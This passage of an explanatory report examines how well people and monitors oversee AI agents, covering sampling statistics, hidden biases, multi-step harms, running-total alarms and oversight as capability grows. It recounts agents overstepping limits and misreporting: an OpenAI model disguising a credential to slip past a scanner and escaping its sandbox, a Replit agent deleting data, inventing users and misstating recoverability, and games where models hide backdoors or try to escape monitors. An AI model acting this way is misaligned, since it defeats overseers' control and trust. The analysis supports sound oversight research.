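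Users behave differently when Claude Code presents a plan instead of a single command, and reject 39 percent of plans. They may think harder about a plan, which is easier to compare with what they wanted. But they may also reject safe plans because they prefer another approach, so the figure is not a hit rate. It is still a reason to test whether operators understand more when they make fewer, larger decisions, although a good plan does not prevent errors in carrying it out, as in the aquarium example.

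Anthropic's experiment with paid testers, who each saw one dangerous command, also allows a rough check on whether people catch what an automated safeguard misses. The automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands and missed 116. The testers refused only 6 of those 116, or about 5 percent. At their overall refusal rate of 13.6 percent, they would have refused about 16. In this experiment, people mostly caught commands that the software would have caught anyway. A company that sets its pass mark by the harm it can accept should allow for this overlap.

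The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was under study. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their sensitivity (d') is unknown. Although the comparison favoured its software, the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. These are the cases in which a safety argument is most likely to rely on an operator.

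Salerno and colleagues asked practitioners how they handle such requests, first in 18 interviews and then in the survey. Of the 107 respondents who answered the permissions questions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent said they skim them, and 21 percent said they approve by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first but stopped caring once the requests all began to look alike.

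In the survey, 77 percent of respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 64 percent said the same of requests they did not expect. Because respondents were describing their own habits, these figures do not show how often a working developer would catch a dangerous command.

Respondents also rated their own understanding highly, with 73 percent saying they fully understood what their agents do. Almost half of the interviewees had described their understanding as partial or absent, but the interviews and the survey used different questions, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Within the survey itself, 63 percent said they had doubted whether an agent was really doing what it claimed. Salerno and colleagues warn that people tend to rate their understanding too highly.

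Understanding a permission request may also not be enough. One interviewee approved an action, but the agent did something different from what they expected. Once, while debugging, the same person refused several requests, and the agent stopped asking but kept working. They could not tell whether it had found a legitimate alternative or a way around the refusals. To find out, an operator has to follow what the agent does next, which the permission request does not show.

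Letting people set rules in advance does not clearly solve the problem. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. It compared approval of each action, review by a model, and policies the participants wrote themselves. The participants' policies blocked less overreach, meaning actions beyond what the user wanted, than either of the other methods. When participants could choose a standing rule, they mostly chose "ask", which returned the decision to them while the agent was working. They then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

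### Who took part, and what they had to do

None of these studies tested a random sample of the people who oversee agents. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recruited employees of a large technology firm, and eight of the twelve people who tried the three short presentations had taken part in the preceding study. Zhao and colleagues describe their eight participants as a small and rather homogeneous group. The researchers who tried Atlas were between 20 and 35 years old, and six of the fourteen had built a research agent. Salerno and colleagues found practitioners through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

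These people probably know more about AI agents than most operators will. A clerk who supervises an agent that handles insurance claims may find a trace much harder to read than a software engineer does, but may also spot a wrong claim that the engineer would miss. The studies cannot show which effect is larger. Most participants also had little to lose from a mistake, whereas Grigorev was overseeing his own platform. Having more at stake might make people at work more careful, though it was not enough to protect Grigorev.

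The tasks also favoured the participants in other ways. In most of the studies, people reviewed finished runs, so no agent was waiting for a decision and no harm could occur while they read. In the studies of finished runs that counted missed errors, at least half of the agent's answers were wrong, a far higher share than an operator would normally see. People miss more targets when targets are rare, at least in visual search, so the same participants might have caught a smaller share of the errors at work. No study of a display followed its users beyond a single session, except for a week in which six people used Atlas freely. The results therefore cannot show whether operators get better or worse at reading traces over time.

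Despite these differences, people reviewing several kinds of material judged what they could easily assess, such as whether a plan made sense, a summary seemed complete or a request looked familiar. The faults were often elsewhere, for example in a price that the agent had guessed. A company could therefore place some of its planted faults inside a sensible plan, behind a familiar request and in a run that ends with a well-written report.

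The hit rates should not be used to set a pass mark, because they come from fewer people than that would usually require. The two experiments that checked people's answers about agents' traces against a known truth were the one in AgentGUI, with eight participants, and the last study of Magentic-UI, with twelve.

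## Harm that builds up across many actions

An operator can correctly understand every action they review and still miss serious harm. The tests described so far present one trajectory at a time, but a large deployment produces far more work than anyone reads. Some harms also build up across many actions and can't be seen in any single one.

Suppose an online marketplace runs agents that take a million actions a day for its sellers, such as answering customers, ordering stock and issuing refunds. Each day its operators draw 300 of these at random, check them against the logs and find nothing wrong. Harmful actions may still be happening too rarely to turn up in the sample. The agents may have a slight bias that shows only over thousands of choices, or may be combining harmless steps into a harmful sequence. They may also be influencing all the sellers in the same way, which no one could see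 from a single seller's records.

### Harm too rare for the sample

If a fraction p of all actions is harmful, the chance that 300 random actions include no harmful ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. For p = 1 percent, that chance is 4.9 percent. A sample of 300 with no harmful actions therefore rules out rates above about 1 percent at 95 percent confidence, but it doesn't rule out lower rates. The rule of three approximates this upper limit as 3/n for a sample of n actions with none harmful.

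At a million actions a day, 1 percent is 10,000 harmful actions. The clean sample can't rule out that many, though it isn't evidence of them either. If the true rate were 0.1 percent, the agents would take 1,000 harmful actions a day, and the operators would still see a clean sample on 74 percent of days.

This limit assumes that operators recognise every harmful action they review. If they catch only 71 percent, like the twenty operators in the scoring example, the limit rises to about 1.4 percent (1 percent divided by 0.71), or 14,000 harmful actions a day.

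Reviewing more actions lowers the limit slowly. After thirty days without finding a harmful action, the operators would have reviewed 9,000 actions, and the limit would be about 330 harmful actions a day. They would have to review three million actions without finding a harmful one to lower the limit to one a day, even if they could recognize every harmful action they reviewed.

Engineers of safety-critical systems know this problem well. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) explains that n hours of testing without a failure, taken alone, give only about an even chance of another n hours without one. Commercial aircraft must have fewer than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and showing this by testing alone would take around 115,000 years. Manufacturers instead combine testing with a thorough understanding of the design.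 If they are already 95 percent confident that a system contains no faults, n hours without a failure can support a prediction of about 10n more.

That tenfold reduction does not apply to the marketplace, because Bloomfield and Rushby consider the necessary understanding infeasible for current machine learning. They also say that any statistical claim of this kind requires testers to draw cases at random from real use and judge each one correctly, and requires the future to resemble the past. A new model breaks the last condition, so the count of clean actions should restart at zero.

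### Small biases

The marketplace's ordering agent often chooses between two wholesalers whose offers are equally good on average. Suppose it picks the first wholesaler 52 percent of the time. In a sample of 300 choices, the first would get about 156 orders instead of 150, but chance alone commonly moves the count by nine in either direction.

The number of choices needed to tell 52 percent from 50 percent is:

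n = [(1.96 √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 √(0.52 × 0.48)) / 0.02]² ≈ 4,900

Here 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent, and 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of noticing the bias. The formula squares the size of the bias, so detecting a 51 percent preference would take about four times as many choices, or 19,600.

If the agents make 100,000 such choices a day, the first wholesaler receives 4,000 more daily orders than its rival. That could eventually drive the rival out of business and leave the sellers with one supplier. If the agents were choosing between equally qualified job applicants, the same 2-point bias would be discrimination.

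Understanding individual choices better would not help the operator here. Each order is defensible, and half of all orders would have gone to the first wholesaler anyway, so a comprehension test contains no faulty trajectory for them to find.

Testers can find the bias with far fewer cases if they rerun the agent with one input changed, as described earlier for establishing its reasons. They let the agent choose between two offers, then swap the wholesalers' names and let it choose again. An agent that chooses by merit picks the same offer both times, so each name wins once. Suppose the agent chooses by merit in 96 percent of cases and by name in the other 4 percent, which produces the 52 percent preference. In 200 swapped pairs, the favoured name would win both times in about eight pairs, and the other name in none. Even a split of six pairs to none would occur by chance only about 3 percent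 of the time, so 400 runs can reveal a bias that would take 4,900 ordinary observations to detect. In practice the agent's choices also vary at random, which raises the number of runs needed. Testers also have to suspect that names matter before they think of swapping them.

### Harmful sequences

Reading an internal document is usually harmless, and so is sending an email. If the document contains passwords and the email goes outside the company, the two together are a data leak. *SafetyDrift* (2026) uses this example to define a failure in which every action passes a safety check given its immediate context, but the full sequence of actions violates a safety rule.

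Reviewing random actions rarely catches such failures. Suppose a harmful result takes four steps and the company reviews 5 percent of actions, each chosen independently. The chance that all four steps are sampled is 0.05⁴, so reviewers would see the full sequence in about 6 of every million harmful cases. They would see at least one step in 18.5 percent of cases, but would correctly judge that step harmless on its own.

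Older technology has failed in the same way. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish component failures, in which a part breaks, from system failures, which often arise when parts that all work as specified interact in ways nobody expected. Their examples include the accident at Three Mile Island and the banking collapse of 2008. They trace many such failures to engineers who defined the system too narrowly. Operators who check an AI's actions one at a time make the same mistake by treating each action as the whole system.

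Huang (2026), in *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why*, argues that the same gap exists in how people give agents permission. A user asks for a task, the software requests approval for individual operations, and the harm appears in the outcome, which nobody approved. Huang adds that Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not specify whether oversight has to work at the level of the task, the operation or the outcome.

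Huang's main case fits this account only in part. An investor spent days building a product with a coding agent from the company Replit. On the ninth day the agent deleted the records of 1,206 executives, invented 4,000 users to cover up the damage and wrongly told him that the data could not be recovered. Deleting 1,206 records is harmful on its own, although Huang attributes the result to a series of many unchallenged operations. A request to confirm the deletion command could have prevented the loss if the investor had understood it correctly.

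### OpenAI's long-running model

A better-documented case comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026). OpenAI had given some of its staff access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. During one task, the model found that other systems had submitted successful private solutions, and it tried to retrieve them from the evaluation's servers. When a scanner detected a login credential and blocked one attempt, the model disguised the credential so that the scanner would not recognise it.

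OpenAI concluded that each step in such a sequence can look acceptable even though nobody would approve the outcome. But the evidence is stronger against automated checks of single actions than against human readers, because the model wrote in both its comments to the user and its reasoning text that it was working around the scanner. An operator who read either would have known what was happening. Without these explanations, the model's actions would have been much harder to follow.

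In another incident, the model was competing in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. Its instructions were to post results only to OpenAI's internal chat, but the contest's rules were to post them on GitHub. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to keep it off the internet, and posted its results publicly. OpenAI soon closed the post, but other contestants had already seen the method, and six later record entries cite it. Reviewing the trajectory could have shown how the results got out, but not where they went afterwards.

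OpenAI paused access to the model and wrote new tests based on the incidents. It also trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and gave users a clearer view of its work. The main change was a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is getting around a limit. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether the work should continue. This leaves the user with fewer trajectories to understand, but they still have to understand the ones the monitor pauses.

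To test the monitor, OpenAI put the model back into a small set of situations in which it had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of its unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no counts, and the model did not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the replays. One missed action was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop if it had not timed out. OpenAI may be right that this did little damage, but a company that rates severity by the damage a command could have done would rate it higher.

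OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the several weeks that followed. Without knowing the number of sessions, an outsider can't use the rule of three to work out how reassuring that is.

### Effects across a population

A change can improve each person's work and still leave the group as a whole worse off. The clearest evidence comes from story writing. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. Some wrote unaided, some could ask the language model GPT-4 for one story idea, and some could ask it for up to five. Another 600 people then rated six stories each, at first without knowing which writers had access to AI.

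Writers with access to five ideas scored 8.1 percent higher on novelty than unaided writers, and 9.0 percent higher on usefulness, which covered how suitable and publishable the story was. The least creative writers gained the most. But the stories in both aided groups were more alike. Doshi and Hauser used software to convert each story into numbers that represent its meaning, then compared each story with the average of the others in its group. Similarity rose by 0.87 points on a 100-point scale with one idea and by 0.72 points with up to five. Those increases equal 10.7 and 8.9 percent of the range of scores among unaided stories.

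A reader who rated every story with perfect accuracy would have recommended the AI's help and had no reason to suspect that it was narrowing the range of stories. Doshi and Hauser compare the result to a social dilemma, in which each writer does better by using AI but readers as a group have less variety to choose from.

Later work supports both halves of the finding. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined 28 studies with 8,214 participants. People working with AI were somewhat more creative than people working alone (g = 0.27), but their ideas were much less diverse (g = −0.86), though the diversity figure rests on only six observations. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) found that ideas from GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less diverse than people's ideas in all five datasets, with differences ranging from small to very large (d = 0.38 to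 5.54). *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which human essays added two to eight times as much to the diversity of the collection as GPT-4's essays did.

The effect also appears in chess. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 players who used AI to analyse their games. Their play improved, but they converged on similar openings.

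The loss of diversity may be smaller when people work with an AI for longer. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) found that people gradually moved away from the AI's first suggestions and recovered much, but not all, of the lost diversity.

Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, provide a formula for how the loss grows with use. Take two works at random from a population in which a fraction x of people use the same AI agent. Their average difference is:

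D(x) = (1 − x)² D₀₀ + 2x(1 − x) D₀₁ + x² D₁₁

D₀₀ is the average difference between two unaided works, D₁₁ between two aided works, and D₀₁ between one of each. Suppose D₀₀ and D₀₁ are both 0.60 and D₁₁ is 0.40. The formula then reduces to 0.60 − 0.20x², where x is the share of people who use the agent. Diversity is 0.598 when a tenth of people use the agent, 0.55 when half do and 0.40 when everyone does. A trial in which a tenth of people use the agent would show one hundredth of the diversity loss that occurs when everyone does.

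In experiments, Nguyen and colleagues asked for short stories and for explanations of strange events, such as stars disappearing one by one. People suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy and an artist erasing an illusion. Three of the AI's suggestions were about drifting dark matter. As more people used the agent, average quality rose but diversity fell, most steeply when people copied the agent's answer. Using several models and letting people develop ideas with the agent reduced the loss of diversity.

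AI agents can cause harm by making similar decisions. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) reviews research on algorithmic monoculture, in which many organisations rely on the same model and so tend to make the same errors. Suppose 1,000 sellers let their agents choose payment software, and every product has a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw each year. If the agents choose many different products, about ten sellers a year will be affected. If they all choose the same one, nobody will be affected in most years, but each year there is a 1 percent chance that all 1,000 will be. Each seller's operator sees a 1 percent risk in either case and may be right to accept it.

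### Choosing what to review

A company can catch many more harmful sequences, without reading more, by reviewing 5 percent of its trajectories from beginning to end instead of 5 percent of individual actions. Out of a million harmful cases, reviewers would then see all four steps in 50,000 rather than about six.

Reviewing whole sessions gives a weaker bound on how common harm is. The median coding session in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's data has 59 actions, so operators who can read 300 actions can review about five sessions. If all five are clean, the operators can only rule out that more than 45 percent of sessions are harmful. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take 300 clean sessions, or 100 hours of review at twenty minutes per session.

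Reviewing whole trajectories also misses any sequence that spans several of them. An agent might copy passwords into its notes on Monday and send those notes to a supplier on Thursday, during another task. To catch this, reviewers have to follow the data or the customer account across tasks. Even then, a 5 percent sample misses 95 percent of harmful cases. A sample of that size is enough to find a recurring pattern, but not to stop a one-time disaster.

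Operators can also sample high-stakes actions more heavily. Suppose that 10,000 of the marketplace's million daily actions delete data, move money or change access rights. A random sample of 300 would include about three of them, and even if all three were harmless, up to 63 percent of the high-stakes actions could still be harmful. If the operators instead review 200 of these actions and 100 of the others, and find no harm in either group, the upper limit for the high-stakes group falls to 1.5 percent, or about 150 actions a day. The limit for the other actions rises from 1 percent to 3 percent.

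Estimating the total number of harmful actions from such a sample requires correcting for the weighting. Each harmful action found in the high-stakes group represents 50 like it (10,000/200), and each one found in the low-stakes group represents 9,900. Weighting also depends on knowing in advance which actions matter. Every step in a harmful sequence may be in the low-stakes group, so the company should always sample some actions from that group.

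### Measuring outcomes

A company can check the combined effects of actions instead of reading more of them. The marketplace could compare each wholesaler's share of orders, the total amount refunded and the list of accounts with special access rights against what its sellers intended. These checks cover all actions, including those nobody reviewed.

Huang cites a proposal from Google DeepMind that people should delegate a task to an agent only if software can verify its outcome. The rule would allow a task like "move all orders more than two years old to the archive", but it would exclude much of what people want from agents, such as writing a good reply to an angry customer, because nobody can fully specify the results of such tasks beforehand.

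Measuring outcomes also reveals harm only after it has begun, so it is better suited to gradual harm than to sudden harm such as the deletion of a database. Some outcomes are visible only to whoever holds everyone's data. For example, a marketplace can find out that a thousand of its sellers have chosen the same payment software, but a single seller cannot.

### Running totals with alarms

Small deviations become easier to see when operators add them up. The standard method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

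Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − m − k)

Here xₜ is the measurement for day t, m is its normal value and k is an allowance for ordinary variation, usually half the shift that the company wants to detect. The total starts at zero and never falls below it. The alarm goes off when the total exceeds a chosen threshold h.

Suppose one group of sellers' agents makes 1,000 choices a day between the two wholesalers. An even split gives m = 500 and a 52 percent preference would give 520, so k = 10. The company sets h at 50.

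| Day | Orders to the first wholesaler | Difference from 510 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 507 | −3 | 0 |
| 2 | 519 | +9 | 9 |
| 3 | 526 | +16 | 25 |
| 4 | 514 | +4 | 29 |
| 5 | 529 | +19 | 48 |
| 6 | 522 | +12 | 60 (alarm) |

None of these days looks unusual on its own, because an even split gives each wholesaler between 469 and 531 orders on 95 percent of days. With these settings, the alarm takes about six days on average to detect a 52 percent preference, and goes off falsely about once in 290 days. With a lower threshold, the alarm would detect the bias sooner but go off falsely more often. To detect a bias towards the other wholesaler, the company needs a second total that counts in the opposite direction.

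A company that tracks 200 such totals should expect about two false alarms every three days, and operators may start to ignore them. A true alarm shows only that the share of orders has changed, and the reason may be innocent, such as a price cut. The normal value also needs an independent basis. If the company calculates it from the agent's past choices, a bias present from the start will count as normal. If the company recalculates it every month, a slow drift may also come to count as normal.

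Running totals can also limit what an agent does within one task. An agent with permission to issue refunds of up to £40 could pay out £20,000 in 500 steps without exceeding that limit. A daily cap on the total would stop it, even if no operator noticed anything wrong with any individual refund.

### Summaries of many actions

A language model can condense trajectories when there are too many for people to read. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic gives the example of a user who asks its model Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A reviewer can't tell which from a single click, but might be able to from thousands. Anthropic therefore has a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries, so that a reviewer can see patterns of use.

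*Clio* (2024) describes a related system, also from Anthropic, that finds common patterns across many conversations while protecting users' privacy. The system has helped Anthropic detect coordinated misuse that was invisible in any one conversation. Unlike a running total, it can also reveal problems that nobody had thought to look for.

But summaries can lose the details that matter. Suppose each summary keeps any given detail 90 percent of the time, and the reviewer reads the third level of summaries. A given detail then reaches the reviewer 73 percent of the time. All four steps of a harmful sequence reach the reviewer only 28 percent of the time, if the losses are independent. The true figure could well be lower, because a summariser keeps what seems important and each of the four steps seems trivial. In Grigorev's case, a reasonable summary might have been that the agent had unpacked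 an archive for comparison and was removing duplicates.

A company can reduce this risk by using ordinary software, rather than the summariser, to list every deletion, every use of a password and every transfer of data out of the company. It should also plant harmful sequences in some trajectories and check how many of these sequences a reviewer can reconstruct from the summary alone.

### The same problem across a society

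Measuring outcomes works only as long as the measure reflects what people want. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes how measures could stop doing so across a whole society. Machine learning is good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure over short periods. For example, it is easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to raise someone's reported satisfaction than to help them live well. Powerful AI systems could therefore reduce complaints about the police by suppressing them, or raise profits by manipulating customers.

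Christiano expects that people would at first notice such failures and correct them with better measures and new restrictions, but that the whole system would eventually become too complex for human reasoning to repair. People would really be getting richer in the meantime, so well-informed observers could disagree in good faith about whether anything had gone wrong, and there might never be a moment when everyone recognised the failure.

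In the discussion below the essay, Christiano describes a case much like the marketplace's review of sampled actions. Developers might train an AI to act so that people would approve of a video of the results. He thinks these videos could still look fine after things had gone badly wrong, because people would have to understand facts too complicated for them to follow in order to see the problem.

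The researcher Carl Shulman objected there that such an in-between state would not last. He argued that people with fairly trustworthy AI would use it to build better AI and undo the damage, while people who had lost the power to do so would soon lose nearly all control. Christiano accepted that the slow phase might look brief to an outsider, but thought it was people's last chance to prevent the worst. He also thought it more likely than not that people would solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe. If Shulman is right, society-wide measurements would help only if they revealed the problem early.

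*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control over their future even if no AI system sought power. Economies and states serve people partly because they need human contributions. Around 60 percent of US economic output pays for labour, and governments depend on their citizens' taxes and cooperation. Strikes, boycotts and protests lose much of their force if AI replaces people's work. Companies and governments that keep people in charge may also fall behind those that don't.

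Protecting people in one area can weaken them in another. If a government taxes AI companies to support citizens who have lost their jobs, the citizens keep their income. But the government then no longer depends on taxes from those citizens, so it has less reason to listen to them.

Kulveit and colleagues stress that all this can happen while every AI system follows its instructions. Operators could then understand every trajectory perfectly and find nothing to stop. They propose measuring the change directly, for example through the AI share of economic output, the proportion of major company decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws. They admit that nobody has an external standard for how well an economy or a state serves people, and they think nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

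Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that such accounts leave out people's resistance. He observes that the feedback loops in Kulveit and colleagues' scenario only make things worse, whereas past societies have reinterpreted, fought over and redirected new technologies. The expectation of powerful AI could provoke a major conflict before the technology arrives.

Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and organise, and answer that they might not manage to, because companies that profit from AI would use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion. Neither side offers a way to estimate how strong public resistance would be. Jedlička's objection is most convincing for harms that people feel directly, such as losing a job, and less so for a small bias in millions of decisions, which the people it harms may never discover.

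## When the system's work exceeds what operators know

Reviewing whole trajectories helps only if someone can understand them, and that may become harder as AI systems improve. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) reports that the model used class field towers, a tool from a distant branch of mathematics. On the day of the announcement, nine mathematicians published a paper that verified the argument and explained it in terms their colleagues could follow. An operator without their training could have read every line of the model's work and still not known whether it was right.

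The erosion argument predicts that operators will face this situation more and more often:

1. As AI systems become more capable, they increasingly act on knowledge that their operators lack.
2. Operators cannot judge the reasons for an action if they lack the knowledge behind it.
3. Operators who cannot judge the reasons misread more of the actions.
4. So the better the systems get, the less of their work operators read correctly.

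Eliezer Yudkowsky argues in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* (2022) that a plan powerful enough to be worth requesting from a far more capable system would rest on something people don't know, so they could not predict its results from their own knowledge. If they could foresee all the plan's effects, the system would have to be weaker than they are in that field. Roman Yampolskiy argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of AI* that for some decisions of an advanced system, no explanation can be both fully accurate and simple enough for people to understand. Joe Carlsmith is more cautious in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), treating barriers to understanding as one of several reasons advanced systems could be unusually hard to control.

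Operators rarely need the complete account that Yampolskiy thinks impossible. Grigorev needed only to be told that the state file now listed his live platform. Yudkowsky has in mind plans that would change the course of history, but most of what a coding agent does is far more modest. The argument may therefore hold for only some systems and tasks.

### Missing facts and missing concepts

Grigorev lacked a fact that he could have found in a minute by opening a file, and a more capable agent might have pointed it out to him. Following the Erdős proof requires concepts from algebraic number theory that take years to learn. The erosion argument is about missing concepts of this kind. Missing facts may well become less of a problem as agents get better at explaining what they have found.

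How much an operator needs to know also depends on the task. Moving old orders to an archive involves no unfamiliar ideas, however capable the agent is. A company could restrict its agent to work that its engineers understand, but it would give up the tasks where a more capable system is most useful.

Even a company that wanted to do this might not know where the boundary lies. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), writes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others, and that it becomes harder to tell exactly how capable systems are as they overtake people in more respects. An operator who has found an agent mediocre at planning a project may not expect it to know more about the project's database than any colleague does.

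More capable systems can also help their overseers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) defines an "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight a development process needs and the oversight it gets. Automating research could widen or narrow this gap because it changes both what needs checking and people's capacity to check it. That capacity depends on their expertise, working hours and tools, and the erosion argument assumes it stays fixed.

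### Judging work one could not have done

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), Paul Christiano replied to Yudkowsky that in nearly every field of research, checking work is much easier than producing it. For example, finding the two prime factors of 8,633 by hand takes many attempts, but anyone given 89 and 97 can confirm the answer with one multiplication.

An operator can often use the same advantage. Suppose the coding agent at the online shop rewrites a slow database query with a technique that the engineer on duty has never seen. She can run both queries on a copy of the data and compare their results and running times. If a million results match and the new query takes a tenth of the time, she has good grounds to approve it, even though she doesn't understand why it is faster and hasn't judged the agent's reasons for the change.

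Her test gives her little evidence about cases she did not try. A query that returns the right orders today may return the wrong ones when two customers buy the last item at the same moment. To approve the change as safe, she needs to know that no such case exists, but an agent that wanted to cause damage would need to find only one. The advantage of checking over producing can therefore shrink or disappear when the checker has to rule out harm.

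To check the agent's work, the operator also needs results that arrive in time. If the agent proposes a new refund policy because it predicts that customers will stay longer, nobody can confirm the prediction for a year or more. By then the policy may have driven customers away. Some work, such as advice on whether the shop should enter a new market, has no agreed standard of success. The operator then has to rely on how good the reasoning looks, and she has reason to distrust that impression because Wen and colleagues found that training can make wrong answers more convincing.

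Christiano's reply is thus strong for the many actions for which a test can cover what could go wrong, produce a result before the harm occurs, and avoid relying on the agent's own account. A company can sort the actions its requirement covers by whether such a test exists. Where none exists, the company needs operators who share the relevant knowledge, or it should not let the agent act.

### Proofs that nobody yet understands

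Checking works best in mathematics, because a computer can do it. Lean is a language for writing proofs so precisely that software can verify every step. Quartz (2026) reported in August that OpenAI had released solutions to ten problems, each unsolved for at least ten years, with every step verified in Lean. Anyone who trusts the software and has read what the theorems claim can accept them without following the proofs.

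On 6 October, OpenAI released a much larger set of 722 manuscripts, in 372 families of related results. One of its unreleased models had produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that results without a Lean version could contain mistakes. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42 percent of the main results had a Lean version. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error in a proof and revised fourteen others.

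Even when a proof is flawless, people still have to work to understand it. *OpenAI Says Unreleased AI Model Has Solved 372 Maths Problems* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reports that OpenAI had consulted an independent advisory group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton. The group called the release the start of a process, since people still needed time to understand the results and connect them to the rest of mathematics. Until then, mathematicians may know that a theorem is true without knowing why or what else follows from it.

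Software can also approve something that proves less than it seems to. Park describes two attempts to write the Erdős disproof in Lean. In the first, an automated system needed number theory that nobody had yet added to Lean's libraries, so it filled the gaps with placeholders that passed the software's checks but proved nothing. In the second, a team completed its version only by assuming the two deepest results the argument rests on. A reader has to know the subject to notice that these are the parts that matter.

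An operator could face the same difficulty in more ordinary work. Suppose the shop's agent had attached a formal proof to its archiving plan, showing that every order it would delete was in the archive and older than the period in the settings file. The proof would be valid, but customer service would still lose access to a year of orders because someone had changed the period in the file from two years to one. To catch the problem, the operator would have to read the claim and notice that it refers to the file rather than to the request, though she would not need to follow the proof. People did poorly when Siu and colleagues tested them on formal rules, which suggests that this is harder than it sounds.

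Park nevertheless wants AI systems to state the claims on which important decisions depend in a form that software can check, so that auditors no longer have to rely on the system's account of why it is right. He accepts that a valid proof can start from false premises or answer a badly specified question. People would still have a smaller job to do, one that requires judgment about what the company wants, which no proof can supply.

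### Oversight as the gap widens

If the erosion argument is right, an overseer whose own ability stays the same should fail more often as the systems become more capable. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested this with language models on both sides. One model, the Guard, tries to detect or contain another, the Houdini. The researchers played many pairs of models against each other and gave each model a separate Elo rating, the scale used in chess, for each role. The Guard's chance of winning is

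p = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

where G and H are the two ratings. A Guard with the same rating as the Houdini wins half the time, and one that is 400 points behind wins about 9 percent of the time. The researchers then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used its score in a public ranking of chatbots.

They used four games. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a secret killer among them. In Debate, a judge reads an argument between two models and decides which side is right. In Backdoor Code, the Houdini hides a harmful function in a program that still passes its original tests, and the Guard inspects the code. In Wargames, an AI tries to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to stop it, and a third model narrates the events and decides who won.

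More capable Houdinis were harder to oversee in Mafia and Backdoor Code. In Debate and Wargames, their general ability made little difference to how well a Guard of fixed ability did. At least among these models, whether oversight weakens as systems become more capable therefore depends on the task and the arrangement, and a company has some choice about the arrangement.

Backdoor Code also supports the erosion argument less than its result suggests. More capable Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked. Among working backdoors, Engels and colleagues found that more capable models were no better at deceiving the Guard. However, the backdoors were often obvious to human readers, and real attackers can spread an attack over many files, where greater capability may help more.

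None of the overseers in these games was a person. No published study appears to have tested how well people understand successive models while keeping the operators, tasks and displays similar. The closest work concerns automated monitors. In *Monitoring Monitorability*, Guan, Wang and colleagues propose a metric for how much a model's reasoning text reveals about its behaviour, and warn that continued scaling could make this kind of monitoring fragile.

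Companies could collect the missing evidence by keeping the results of the comprehension tests they repeat for each new model. They would have to plant the same faults each time, because a better model will make fewer mistakes, and the remaining ones may be harder to see. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the hit rate from 80 to 70 percent, they would need about 293 independent faulty cases for each model. With five cases per operator and the correlation of 0.1 assumed earlier, that means 82 operators for each model. Few companies have that many, so several would have to pool their results.

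### Reasoning that people can read

An overseer who knows less than the system may still be able to tell what it is doing. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues had GPT-4o monitor the chain of thought of o3-mini, a more capable model, for signs of cheating on coding tasks. The weaker model was an effective monitor, and reading the chain of thought could work far better than watching only o3-mini's actions and outputs.

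*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why such text can be informative. Nearly all leading language models use the Transformer design, which processes each piece of text in a fixed number of layers. Results from later layers can get back to earlier ones only through the words the model writes. A model that has to carry out a long series of steps, each depending on earlier ones, must therefore write some of them down, much as most people need paper for long division. Models also tend to write down reasoning they could have done without writing it, but this tendency is less dependable.

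Neither reason guarantees that the important part appears in the text. A model might write out harmless calculations and leave its purpose unstated, and some harmful actions need little reasoning. Korbak and colleagues also identify four developments that could make the text less useful:

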